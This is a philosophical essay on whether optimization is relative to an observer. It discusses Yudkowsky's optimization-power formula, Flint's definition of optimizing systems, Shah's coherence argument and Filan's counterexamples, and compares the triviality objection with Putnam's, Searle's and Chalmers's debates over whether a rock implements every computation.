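# Is optimization relative to an observer? The choice of target, description and baseline

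## What must be chosen before optimization can be measured?

In mathematics and computer science, optimization is the search for the best element in a set of candidates. Whoever poses the problem specifies in advance an objective function, which scores each candidate, and a feasible region, which determines what counts as a candidate. People also use the word for physical processes, such as a crew building a house from timber, a tree growing to its full height, or natural selection shaping an eye. Nobody has written down the problem for these processes, so a person who wants to say that one of them optimized something, and by how much, must first specify the score and the candidates.

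Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agents are, has not settled whether nature or the observer supplies the target, description and baseline. Dovetail, a research group in that field, writes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Biologists meet the same difficulty. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) gives photon counting in vision as an example of something done about as well as a living system could do it, but warns that any claim of the form "the organism maximizes X" needs a mathematically precise X, and that there may be several competing ways to formalize it.

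### The choices, made on one car

Calling a system highly optimized requires first choosing a *state space*, the set of distinct conditions that a description allows the system to be in. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. He starts with every possible arrangement of those atoms, almost none of which are vehicles. He then narrows the space to running vehicles, and then to the arrangements produced by shuffling the parts of the air conditioner. The Corolla stands out in all three spaces, but the alternatives it is compared with are different in each.

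Two arrangements of a car's atoms that differ only in the position of one atom in a door panel are separate states on the finest description, but any buyer would call them the same car. *Coarse-graining* means grouping fine-grained states into larger cells and treating each cell as a single state.

The next thing to choose is a *preference ordering*, a ranking of states or outcomes from worse to better. Yudkowsky ranks the vehicles from the perspective of a human user, so a Corolla with a dead air conditioner ranks below one with a working air conditioner. The word "preference" can mislead, because nobody has to hold the ranking. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of objects rolling into a crater, where one can rank positions by depth without supposing that anything wants to be at the bottom. An ordering records which of two states is better, but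 not by how much.

The *target* is the set of states that someone takes the system to be optimizing toward. It can be given as a plain set, such as the arrangements of atoms that make a working car, or as the highest-ranked states in an ordering. One must also choose a *baseline*, a probability distribution over outcomes that represents the absence of optimization. One baseline is to draw an arrangement of atoms at random. Another is to leave finished car parts in a shed for a year, and a working car would be less improbable under this baseline than under the first.

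A *frame* consists of all these choices plus the system's boundary, which determines whether the system is the car, the factory, or the factory with its engineers. A *goal attribution* is a claim, made within a frame, that a given system has a given target. One problem with such claims is that an observer can pick a *post-hoc target*, chosen after the outcome is known so that the outcome satisfies it. Another is that there may be *coextensive targets*, different targets that agree on every state observed so far. For example, a factory that has only ever made cars that both run and pass inspection fits "make cars that run" and "make cars that pass inspection" equally well. Some writers hope to choose among targets by *description length*, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language.

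### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky turned the intuition about the Corolla into a number, in that essay and again in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that occurred. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Find the baseline probability of the whole collection, and take minus its logarithm to base two. The result is the *optimization power* of the outcome, in bits:

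$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\{y : y \succeq x\})$$

Here x is the achieved outcome, P is the baseline, and y ⪰ x means that y ranks at least as high as x. The formula uses the whole collection of such y, not just x, because in a large enough space every exact outcome is extremely improbable, including the exact arrangement of a rubbish heap. The Corolla differs from the heap because very few arrangements do as well or better.

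Suppose a system can end in any of eight states, ranked from 0 (worst) to 7 (best), and all eight are equally likely under the baseline.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well, so twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Because the scale is logarithmic, bits from unrelated tasks can be added. If a system lands in the best quarter on one task and the best eighth on an unrelated one, and success means doing at least that well on both, the joint probability is 1/32 and the total is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

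The number of bits can change with the description even when the physical event stays the same, with the system ending in state 7. Reversing the ranking reduces the 3 bits to 0. With the original ranking, a baseline that gives state 7 half of the probability reduces them to 1. Adding eight worse states to the original list, with all sixteen equally likely, raises them to 4.

The formula does not select one of these descriptions. Yudkowsky takes the ordering from the optimization process itself. If an observer does not know the ordering, Yudkowsky proposes inferring it from part of the evidence, then inferring the optimization power, and then testing both against further outcomes. This method presupposes that there is an ordering to find.

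His account of the baseline is ambiguous. He first treats it as a random selection from the space of outcomes, which in a finite space amounts to counting them, and later as the probability of the event "in the absence of optimization". The two coincide only if an unoptimized world would produce every outcome equally often, and most would not. For example, a ball dropped on a hillside comes to rest in some places more often than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which can stand for either of two different baselines, what one expects if one does nothing or what one expects after some default action.

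A baseline isn't always necessary. Dovetail explains in *Order-theoretic optimization* that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system's path through its states goes up or down. Comparing how strongly two paths optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value and so also records how much better one outcome is than another.

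Recent formal work still takes these inputs as given. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a "Boltzmann optimizer", a mathematical device that starts with an initial distribution and a value function and moves probability toward states with higher value. In its four-state illustration, an optimizing power of 0 leaves the initial distribution unchanged, a power of 1 raises the probabilities of the two best states, and a power of 10 raises only the probability of the best state.

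### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A *perturbation* is an outside change that someone makes to a system or its surroundings to see how it responds.

His opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program eventually prints the same answer. A building crew sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint behaves in much the same way. If an intruder takes down a wall, the crew rebuilds it. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are still rolling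 changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint treats builders and timber as one system and does not require any part of it to be "the optimizer". A tree counts as an optimizing system, even though no one could divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

Flint says that he looks mainly at robustness, and Yudkowsky at the improbability of the final configuration. The two tests can disagree, as they do about a bottle cap, an example Flint borrows from Daniel Filan. If the baseline lets water molecules wander freely in and out of the bottle, finding them all inside is extremely improbable, so Yudkowsky's formula gives a large number of bits. Flint doesn't count the bottle cap as an optimizing system, because the target (all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin of attraction. If one molecule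 is put outside, nothing brings it back. The tests disagree in the other direction about a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system, which becomes stronger when he adds a robot that lifts the ball over barriers. But if the baseline already includes the valley and gravity, Yudkowsky's formula gives the ball almost no bits.

Flint's account still requires several choices, though it may seem to remove the preference ordering by inferring the target from where the system goes. He writes that optimizing systems are discovered, not designed.

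The first is how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. The definition requires a "small" target set but sets no ratio. A set that lacks just one configuration of the basin is smaller than the basin, but presumably not small enough. Flint argues that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. It drifts toward maximum entropy, roughly a state of uniform disorder, so one might call disorder its target. But disordered configurations fill almost the entire space, so a configuration drawn at random would almost certainly be one of them. This argument is sensible, but it relies on a probability measure over configurations, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky needed for his baseline.

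One must also choose which perturbations matter. The ball recovers from a shove, but not from being reshaped into a cube. The robot copes with a barrier, but a single flipped bit in its memory may stop it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint accepts that every system is robust along some dimensions and fragile along others. In a review published with the essay, one reader argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot, by definition, change where it ends up. If that is right, whether a system counts as optimizing depends on where one draws the edge of the basin.

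The time period must also be chosen, because any sealed chamber, including the crew and house inside it, eventually runs down into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time T. He leaves the choice of state space only partly open. For a computer, he insists on using the physical configurations of its atoms, not the numbers that the program manipulates, so that the analysis covers the whole system. But for the tree, he picks a sealed box of soil and air a hundred metres on each side "for the sake of concreteness".

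### Four meanings of "observer-relative"

The statement that optimization is relative to an observer can mean at least four different things, and a person may accept one and reject the others.

On the **relational** reading, optimization is like velocity. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are matters of fact, whether or not anyone is standing on the track to observe her. Likewise, the Corolla would have one optimization power relative to a random draw of atoms and another relative to a heap of car parts. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) similarly treats the target as an input, with equations that give a number for any ordering over states. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues defend a related claim about agency.

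The **knowledge** reading makes the amount of optimization depend on what an observer knows. Yudkowsky describes his measure as how surprised one would be by an outcome if one assumed that no optimization process was around, and surprise varies with information. Altair imagines a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. An observer in total ignorance might spread probability evenly over a region of space containing both planets. Someone who knows how much energy the fuel will release can rule out many of those outcomes, and someone who also knows the launch site can rule out more. The better informed the observer, the fewer bits of optimization they assign to the safe arrival. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of the prior question of whether to describe a system as an optimizer at all, calling his test "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". He says a sufficiently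 powerful mind might have no need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. The measure is still not arbitrary, since two observers with the same information and the same way of reasoning from it would reach the same figure.

On the **interest** reading, observers who know the same facts can measure optimization differently because they care about different things. Yudkowsky describes a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics a bit of entropy must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. We care about the switch and not the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to our ordering. An observer who knew the same physical facts but cared as much about the photon as about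 the switch would see no gain. Similarly, a scrap dealer who ranks cars by the copper in them may agree with a driver on every fact about the Corolla and still score it differently.

The **mind-only** reading goes furthest. It holds that optimization exists only in the observer's mind, so a description has nothing in the system to get right or wrong. A dispute in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, put in terms of map (our beliefs) and territory (the world), comes close to this. One commenter complained that if optimization is surprise relative to a prior, then nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which seems to leave out the atom. The reply was that Yudkowsky's formula measures the amount of optimization but does not define optimization. On that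 view, optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering, and whether it moves does not depend on what anyone expected.

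## Does every physical process optimize something?

An observer can pick a target to fit any outcome after the fact. When a landslide buries a road, for example, an observer could say it was optimizing for a buried road. If such targets are allowed, every process optimizes something, and calling a process an optimizer gives no information about it. Dovetail lists this triviality objection among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization* and compares it to the argument that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The group doesn't think the objection is a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to clear it up.

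There are several ways to construct a target that fits any behaviour, and they don't all hold up equally well.

### Targets that nothing can miss

The simplest construction makes the whole state space the target. The system then ends up in the target from any starting point and after any perturbation. But this counts as 0 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's formula, because every state is at least as good as the one reached.

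A constant reward also makes every behaviour optimal, because every course of action earns the same total. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, examines how to infer from an agent's behaviour a reward function, or numerical score for each state, that would make that behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution. Ng and Russell therefore required more than optimality, and they favoured rewards under which departing from the observed behaviour would reduce the total reward as much as possible.

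Both constructions apply to every process, but the score is always 0 bits, so they are not a problem for a measure of how much a system optimizes.

### A utility function made to fit

A more troublesome construction defines a history as the complete sequence of what a system went through, then gives a utility of 1 to the actual history and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies this to agents, arguing that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that rates the actual history above all others.

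Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2018. He was responding to the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The main such theorem, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, says that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Shah replied that this is true of any behaviour whatsoever. Take a system's policy, the rule that determines which action it takes after each possible history, and define

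$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system receives a reward of 1 at every step by following its policy, and would receive less by doing anything else. This is true even of a robot that only twitches.

One commenter pointed out that the construction needs a small change if the process can end. Suppose the policy's third action switches the robot off, so that following the policy earns 3. A robot that disobeyed at the third step, earned 0 for it, and then obeyed for ten more steps would earn 12, so the policy would not be optimal for the utility function built to fit it. Giving no reward after the first disobedience fixes this. Shah had assumed a process that never ends, for which either version works.

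In Yudkowsky's formula, the utility function that singles out the actual history h* gives

$$\mathrm{OP}(h^*) = -\log_2 P(h^*)$$

because no other history ranks as high. The ordering no longer makes any difference, and what remains is just how improbable the exact history was under the baseline. Television static would score extremely well. A rock that the baseline already expects to stay put would score 0 bits, even on the target made for it.

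Shah concluded that "maximizes some utility function" is too weak to capture goal-directed behaviour, not that everything is an optimizer. He also concluded that inferring goals requires a further premise about the system or the people who built it. The construction is therefore a problem for anyone who defines optimizing as maximizing some utility function. No reply to Shah shows otherwise, and the replies instead try to add what that definition lacks.

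In his 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes a utility function of this kind, but denies that this makes every object an optimization process. Nobody can use the function to predict the robot's next twitch, because writing it down requires already knowing the twitches. He compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. For Fernandez, a system is an optimization process if modelling it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. One could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually far quicker to ask what one would do in its position to win.

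Shah answered that this test is too broad if it is meant to identify dangerous systems. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal. Fernandez had already acknowledged that efficiency depends on the modeller's capacities and goals, so his test falls under the knowledge reading of observer-relativity.

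Another reply restricts the utility function to scoring states of the world. If those states contain no record of past actions, we can't simply define the function to reward the robot for whatever it happened to do. Shah asked why we should assume that a system's preferences are about states, and noted that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't express everything people care about.

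In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence does push systems toward goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A later commenter on Shah's argument suggested that this push could come from natural selection and machine training, which both select systems by their results and so tend to weed out those that waste effort going in circles. This may well be right, but it is the kind of further premise that Shah asked for, a claim about which systems are likely to come into existence. It doesn't make the utility function fitted to the twitching robot any more informative.

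### Ranking states in the order visited

An objector can also build a trivial target from states instead of whole histories. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* orders times from earlier to later as well as ordering states, and the objector can copy the time ordering onto the states. If a system passes through a series of states without repeating any, the objector ranks each state above all the ones visited before it and puts the unvisited states at the bottom. The system then moves up the ranking at every step and finishes at the top. If there are N equally likely states, the final state scores log<sub>2</sub> N bits, the most that any outcome could score.

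This fails for a cycle. If a system goes from A to B to C and back to A, then B must rank above A, C above B, and A above C. Orderings are transitive, so A would have to rank above itself. Ranking all three equally avoids the contradiction, but then the system never moves to a higher-ranked state. Yudkowsky gives a biological example in which allele A outcompetes allele B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A. He says one can't interpret evolution as optimizing while it goes through such a cycle. Hilary Putnam's theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton relies on a similar assumption, that the system never returns to exactly the same state.

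An objector can sometimes remove a cycle by describing the states in more detail. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with an apple, she swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and ends up three cents poorer. If the description lists only the fruit, she has gone in a circle. If it also lists her money, she has never been in the same state twice, and ranking each state above the one before it puts being poorer above being richer. The extra detail can also be reasonable. A prisoner who is offered food, water or a book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time, and his choices stop looking circular once the description includes how hungry and thirsty he is.

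Even so, the construction can't work forever in a finite, deterministic system. Such a system eventually repeats a state, and from then on it either stays at rest or cycles through the same states forever. Dovetail similarly suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space.

A commenter on *The ground of optimization* described someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. This person has no target states, because whatever speed they reach, they will try to go faster. The commenter suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to increase. Flint agreed that target sets can't handle open-ended goals like this one, but he worried that with a utility function, every system would count as an optimizing system, because "we can always come up with some preference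 ordering" that explains it. He considered requiring the ordering to have a compact representation, which he thought might be acceptable but "quite dicey".

The commenter doubted that every system would count, and asked about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock stays where it is, and if someone moves it outside the box, it stays there too. If we rank "inside" above "outside", the rock is in the worse state after the move and does nothing to get back. If we rank "outside" higher, the rock started in the worse state and did nothing to leave. The only other option is to rank them equally.

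Flint agreed that only a constant utility function describes the rock, and that the rock's degree of optimization is therefore zero. The exchange moved him toward thinking that a definition based on orderings is possible if paired with a suitable measure of degree. The measure would have to give zero for a constant utility function. It would also have to handle a utility function proportional to entropy. Every physical system tends to increase entropy, but this function gives the vast majority of configurations almost the same score.

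Perturbations make the objection harder to sustain, as the rock also shows. A ranking of states by when they were visited fits one path. A perturbation puts the system on another path, and the same ranking has to fit that one too.

### Thirty coin flips

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted that exact string. A fair coin makes all 2<sup>30</sup> possible strings equally likely, so if we make the observed string the target, we measure 30 bits of optimization power. But we could have done the same with any other string, so a target chosen this way after the flips gives 30 bits every time.

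Things are different if we choose the ordering before flipping the coin. Suppose that we decide in advance that more heads is better.

| Heads in 30 flips | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 1.07 billion | 30 bits |
| 29 | about 1 in 35 million | 25.0 bits |
| 20 | 0.049 | 4.3 bits |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.8 bits |

High scores are now rare. For any ordering fixed in advance, the baseline probability of scoring k bits or more is at most 2<sup>−k</sup>:

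$$P(\mathrm{OP} \geq k) \leq 2^{-k}$$

The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Let w be the lowest-ranked outcome that scores at least k bits. Because of w's score, the outcomes that rank at least as high as w have a total baseline probability of at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. These include every outcome that scores at least k bits, so the total baseline probability of scoring at least k bits is also at most 2<sup>−k</sup>.

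Chance therefore produces 10 bits or more in at most one run out of 1,024. The proof uses the same ordering for every outcome, whereas someone who picks the target after seeing the outcome can choose an ordering to suit it. They can give any string 30 bits this way, even though no single ordering gives 30 bits to every string.

We can also calculate how much a limited amount of hindsight weakens a score. Suppose an observer writes down m orderings in advance and later reports whichever gives the highest score. The probability that at least one gives k bits or more is at most m × 2<sup>−k</sup>. With 1,024 orderings, a reported score of 30 bits is only as impressive as a score of 20 bits from a single ordering. If the observer has a separate ordering for each of the 2<sup>30</sup> strings, the bound rises to 1 and the score means nothing. Penalizing a target for its description length applies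 the same kind of correction when nobody wrote down a list.

We often don't know a system's target before we start watching it. One of Yudkowsky's early readers objected that without a narrow enough prior over preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimization, although he added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most of the things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we observe them. His method of inferring a target from some of the evidence and testing it on the rest relies on this stability. If we infer from the first 30 flips of a fair coin that its target is that exact string, the next 30 flips have about a one in a billion chance of matching it.

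The bound does not give the probability that an optimizer is present. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared optimization power to a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If we know that any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would rarely do that well.

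The bound also doesn't rule out simple mechanisms. A coin with heads on both sides scores 30 bits every time on an ordering we chose in advance. Yudkowsky sees no need to say that such a coin wants to come up heads, since we can just say that it always does.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, described two cases that don't depend on hindsight. He was criticizing definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were absent or randomly rearranged. Under such a definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

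Filan admitted that this example isn't very compelling, because Yudkowsky's account excludes systems that have a simpler mechanical description. His second example was his own liver, which is much harder to describe. If his liver were missing or scrambled, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine the liver doing anything that would make him much richer. The definition therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies substances and makes proteins, though this describes its behaviour less precisely. He later clarified that he considers a liver an optimizer, just not of his income.

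The bound from the coin flips doesn't help here. Anyone could have chosen "more money in Filan's account" as the ordering before examining the liver, and the liver would score highly compared with a random arrangement of its parts. The mistake is to infer that an ordering gives a system's target because the system scores highly on it.

One commenter noted that the cap and the liver are both products of optimization, by a designer and by natural selection respectively, and suggested that the definition may pick out things that are downstream from an optimizer. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. He would rather look at a system's internal workings. For example, we can tell that gradient ascent is an optimization algorithm because we can see that each step improves its objective a little.

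Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in many circumstances where an ordinary cap would come off. The distinguishing feature here is robustness, as it is in Flint's definition, which he says resolves Filan's cases. A reader of Flint's essay objected that his verdict on the cap depends on his choice of a basin of attraction no larger than the target. She suggested letting the basin include every position in a sealed room. An ordinary cap would then fail because of what it does, while a special cap that let water in but not out would pass. This seems to me the better test, because the system's behaviour determines the result. Flint's approach avoids the question about the liver, because it doesn't ask which part of the body is optimizing.

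Filan later found a case where the definition fails in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the definition implies that he isn't optimizing for a win. One commenter replied that if Filan only wanted his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming, and that he might instead have been optimizing for winning by himself. The commenter recognized that choosing goals this way could lead to the triviality objection, that everyone optimizes for exactly what they do, unless the goals have to be simple.

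### What is left of the objection

Some ordinary physical processes count as optimizing even when the target isn't chosen in hindsight. Flint excludes satellites, but the reader who suggested the sealed room pointed out that atmospheric drag gradually brings many of them down. Relative to the target "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth", that reader argued, such a satellite behaves just like a ball in a valley. Another commenter offered the example of a metal bar, which moves toward a uniform temperature from almost any starting distribution of heat. Flint himself accepts that a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle is an optimizing system.

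These are all attractors, states or sets of states that a system settles into from a wide range of starting points. Dovetail tends to "bite this bullet" and count them as optimizers, though it regards agents as the more interesting class. On this view, optimization is common but not universal, because the rock in the box doesn't move toward anything and a frictionless pendulum never settles down.

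Dovetail is therefore right not to worry about targets chosen after the fact, as long as something other than the outcome determines the ordering. But the bound holds for any ordering that someone writes down in advance, including Filan's bank balance, so we can't use it to determine whether the ordering belongs to the system or only to the person who wrote it down.

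## How was the same charge answered for computation?

Philosophers of computation have long faced a charge much like the triviality objection, that a rock runs every program. They wanted to say when a physical system *implements* a computation, or actually carries it out. On the simplest definition, a system implements a computation if we can pair the system's physical states with the computation's states so that both go through matching steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account, and almost everything satisfies it.

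Ian Hinckfuss gave an early example using a pail of water. So much goes on among the water's molecules that some of it might, briefly and by chance, match the steps of a human mind's program. This mattered because many people working on the mind and artificial intelligence believed that anything running the right program has a mind. If rocks and pails run every program, then either they have minds or running a program isn't enough to have one.

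### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam replaced the lucky pail with a proof about all ordinary objects that are open to outside influences. The proof concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Putnam's example takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock, with the automaton meant to go through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07.

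Putnam first assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep changing it slightly. He then divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and collects the exact states the rock passes through in each. Since no state recurs, these collections don't overlap. He puts the odd-numbered collections into one group and the even-numbered ones into another.

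| Minute starting at | Collection of exact states | Group | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s<sub>1</sub> | a | A |
| 12:01 | s<sub>2</sub> | b | B |
| 12:02 | s<sub>3</sub> | a | A |
| 12:03 | s<sub>4</sub> | b | B |
| 12:04 | s<sub>5</sub> | a | A |
| 12:05 | s<sub>6</sub> | b | B |
| 12:06 | s<sub>7</sub> | a | A |

Group a is a *disjunction* of physical states, so the rock is in a whenever it is in s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub> or s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>. The rock therefore goes through abababa, which matches the automaton step for step. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. For one that cycles through P, Q and R, we group s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> and s<sub>7</sub> under P, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>5</sub> under Q, and s<sub>3</sub> and s<sub>6</sub> under R.

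Putnam groups the rock's states according to its history, much like an objector who ranks a system's states in the order it visited them. Chalmers says that critics who complain that the groups change with time misread the proof. Putnam uses the time only to pick out which exact states belong to a group, and membership is fixed after that.

### Searle's wall

Searle said in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

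Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that this wouldn't help. His main claim was that a physical state counts as a 0, a 1 or a step in a program only if somebody assigns it that role. He contrasted computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says we could make one out of pigeons, but people do say that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could be a computer. Similarly, he thought that any chair-shaped objects we found in nature would function as chairs only relative to someone who used or regarded them that way.

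There are two charges to answer. The first is that every system runs every program. The second is that whether a system runs a program is relative to an observer, even if the system could run only a few programs.

Searle's charge of observer-relativity is weaker against optimization when the target is a physical condition. A heated room reaches 20 degrees whether or not anyone has assigned a role to its temperature, although an observer may still be needed to say that 20 degrees is better than 15. The charge is stronger when the target is stated in symbols. Flint's program approaches the square root of two only if we read certain voltages as digits, and on another reading the same voltages would approach a different number. Flint insists on describing the computer by its physical configuration, which avoids this problem, though he had a different reason for doing so.

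The more sweeping charge, that every system does everything, also fails for optimization. Putnam can attach A and B to any physical states because they are blank labels. But "outside the box" already has a physical meaning, and a rock that stays wherever we put it has no tendency to end up outside the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *unlimited pancomputationalism*, on which every system performs every computation, from *limited pancomputationalism*, on which every system performs at least one. The triviality objection to optimization is only that every system optimizes something, which is a counterpart of the limited version.

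### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied to Putnam that if an automaton goes from state A to state B, a system that implements it must go from a state corresponding to A to one corresponding to B *however it came to be in the first state*. Matching only the states the system actually goes through isn't enough. The rock doesn't meet this condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a rock warms in the morning sun and its successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. If we put the rock at the first of those temperatures in the evening, it might not warm to the second. Putnam had argued that the rock's state determines what comes next, but he assumed that we also know what the surroundings will do in the next interval, which Chalmers says is not legitimate.

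The rock also lacks states for parts of the automaton that are never used. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and would alternate between them if it started in either one. Putnam's mapping doesn't assign any physical states of the rock to C and D, let alone show that the rock would move between them.

Putnam dismissed one such demand because it relied on the vague idea of the possible situation most similar to the actual one. Chalmers answers that his own condition concerns all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the relevant state, so it doesn't depend on similarity.

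Chalmers then concedes that a slightly more complicated object passes this test. Suppose that it contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever position we put it. We can label the object's states like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
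| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object alternates between A and B, but it would have alternated between C and D if the dial had been at 2. The object now has the right transitions for every state of the automaton, including those it never enters. Chalmers shows that an object with a clock and a dial implements *every* automaton without inputs, provided the dial has enough positions and the clock never runs out. He thinks most physical systems contain both. For instance, marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

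For optimization, Flint's definition already includes the requirement about what would have happened, which rules out a ranking that fits only one path. But a clock can still meet the requirement, as it could for computation. A lump of rock containing a radioactive element is such a clock if we rank its states by how little of the element is left. If we add more of the element, the lump starts moving up the ranking again, so it seems to satisfy Flint's definition, like a ball in a valley. However, the clock gives much less freedom here than it did for computation. A clock with eight readings has 40,320 possible rankings without ties, and only one of them rises at every step as the clock runs from first reading to last.

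Chalmers's solution was to consider automata with more structure. Adding inputs helps, because the same state can then lead to different successors depending on the input. But a system with a dial and a memory of all its inputs still implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, one machine might output zero for any number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and a memory, the first would count as implementing the second.

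He therefore turned to *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value may depend on the values of the others. A false implementation is still possible, but each region would have to record the state of every region at every step. With three components, the records would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times longer after 100 steps than at the start. Chalmers thinks even such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism underlies each transition.

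Structure of this kind can support attributing a goal to a system. If a heating system brings ten rooms to 20 degrees, and each room can start at any of five temperatures, the system has to correct almost ten million combinations of starting temperatures. But the definition of optimization should not require such structure, because that would exclude a ball rolling into a valley, which has no comparable parts.

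Mark Bishop responded to Chalmers by defending a weaker conclusion than Putnam's. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he argues that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through as it executes a program. Chalmers agrees that the rock can reproduce a trace, but denies that this is enough for implementation. Whether it is enough is a difficult question for consciousness. Tim Maudlin had asked whether a machine's experience could change if an idle part were blocked, since this affects only what the machine *would* have done.

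Optimization raises no such puzzle. If one building crew would repair any damage and another follows a fixed script, they build identical houses when nobody disturbs them, but only the first would have succeeded despite a disturbance. It seems natural to count this as a real difference in how they optimize. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't capture it, because both crews get the same score under the same ordering and baseline.

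### Mappings made to order

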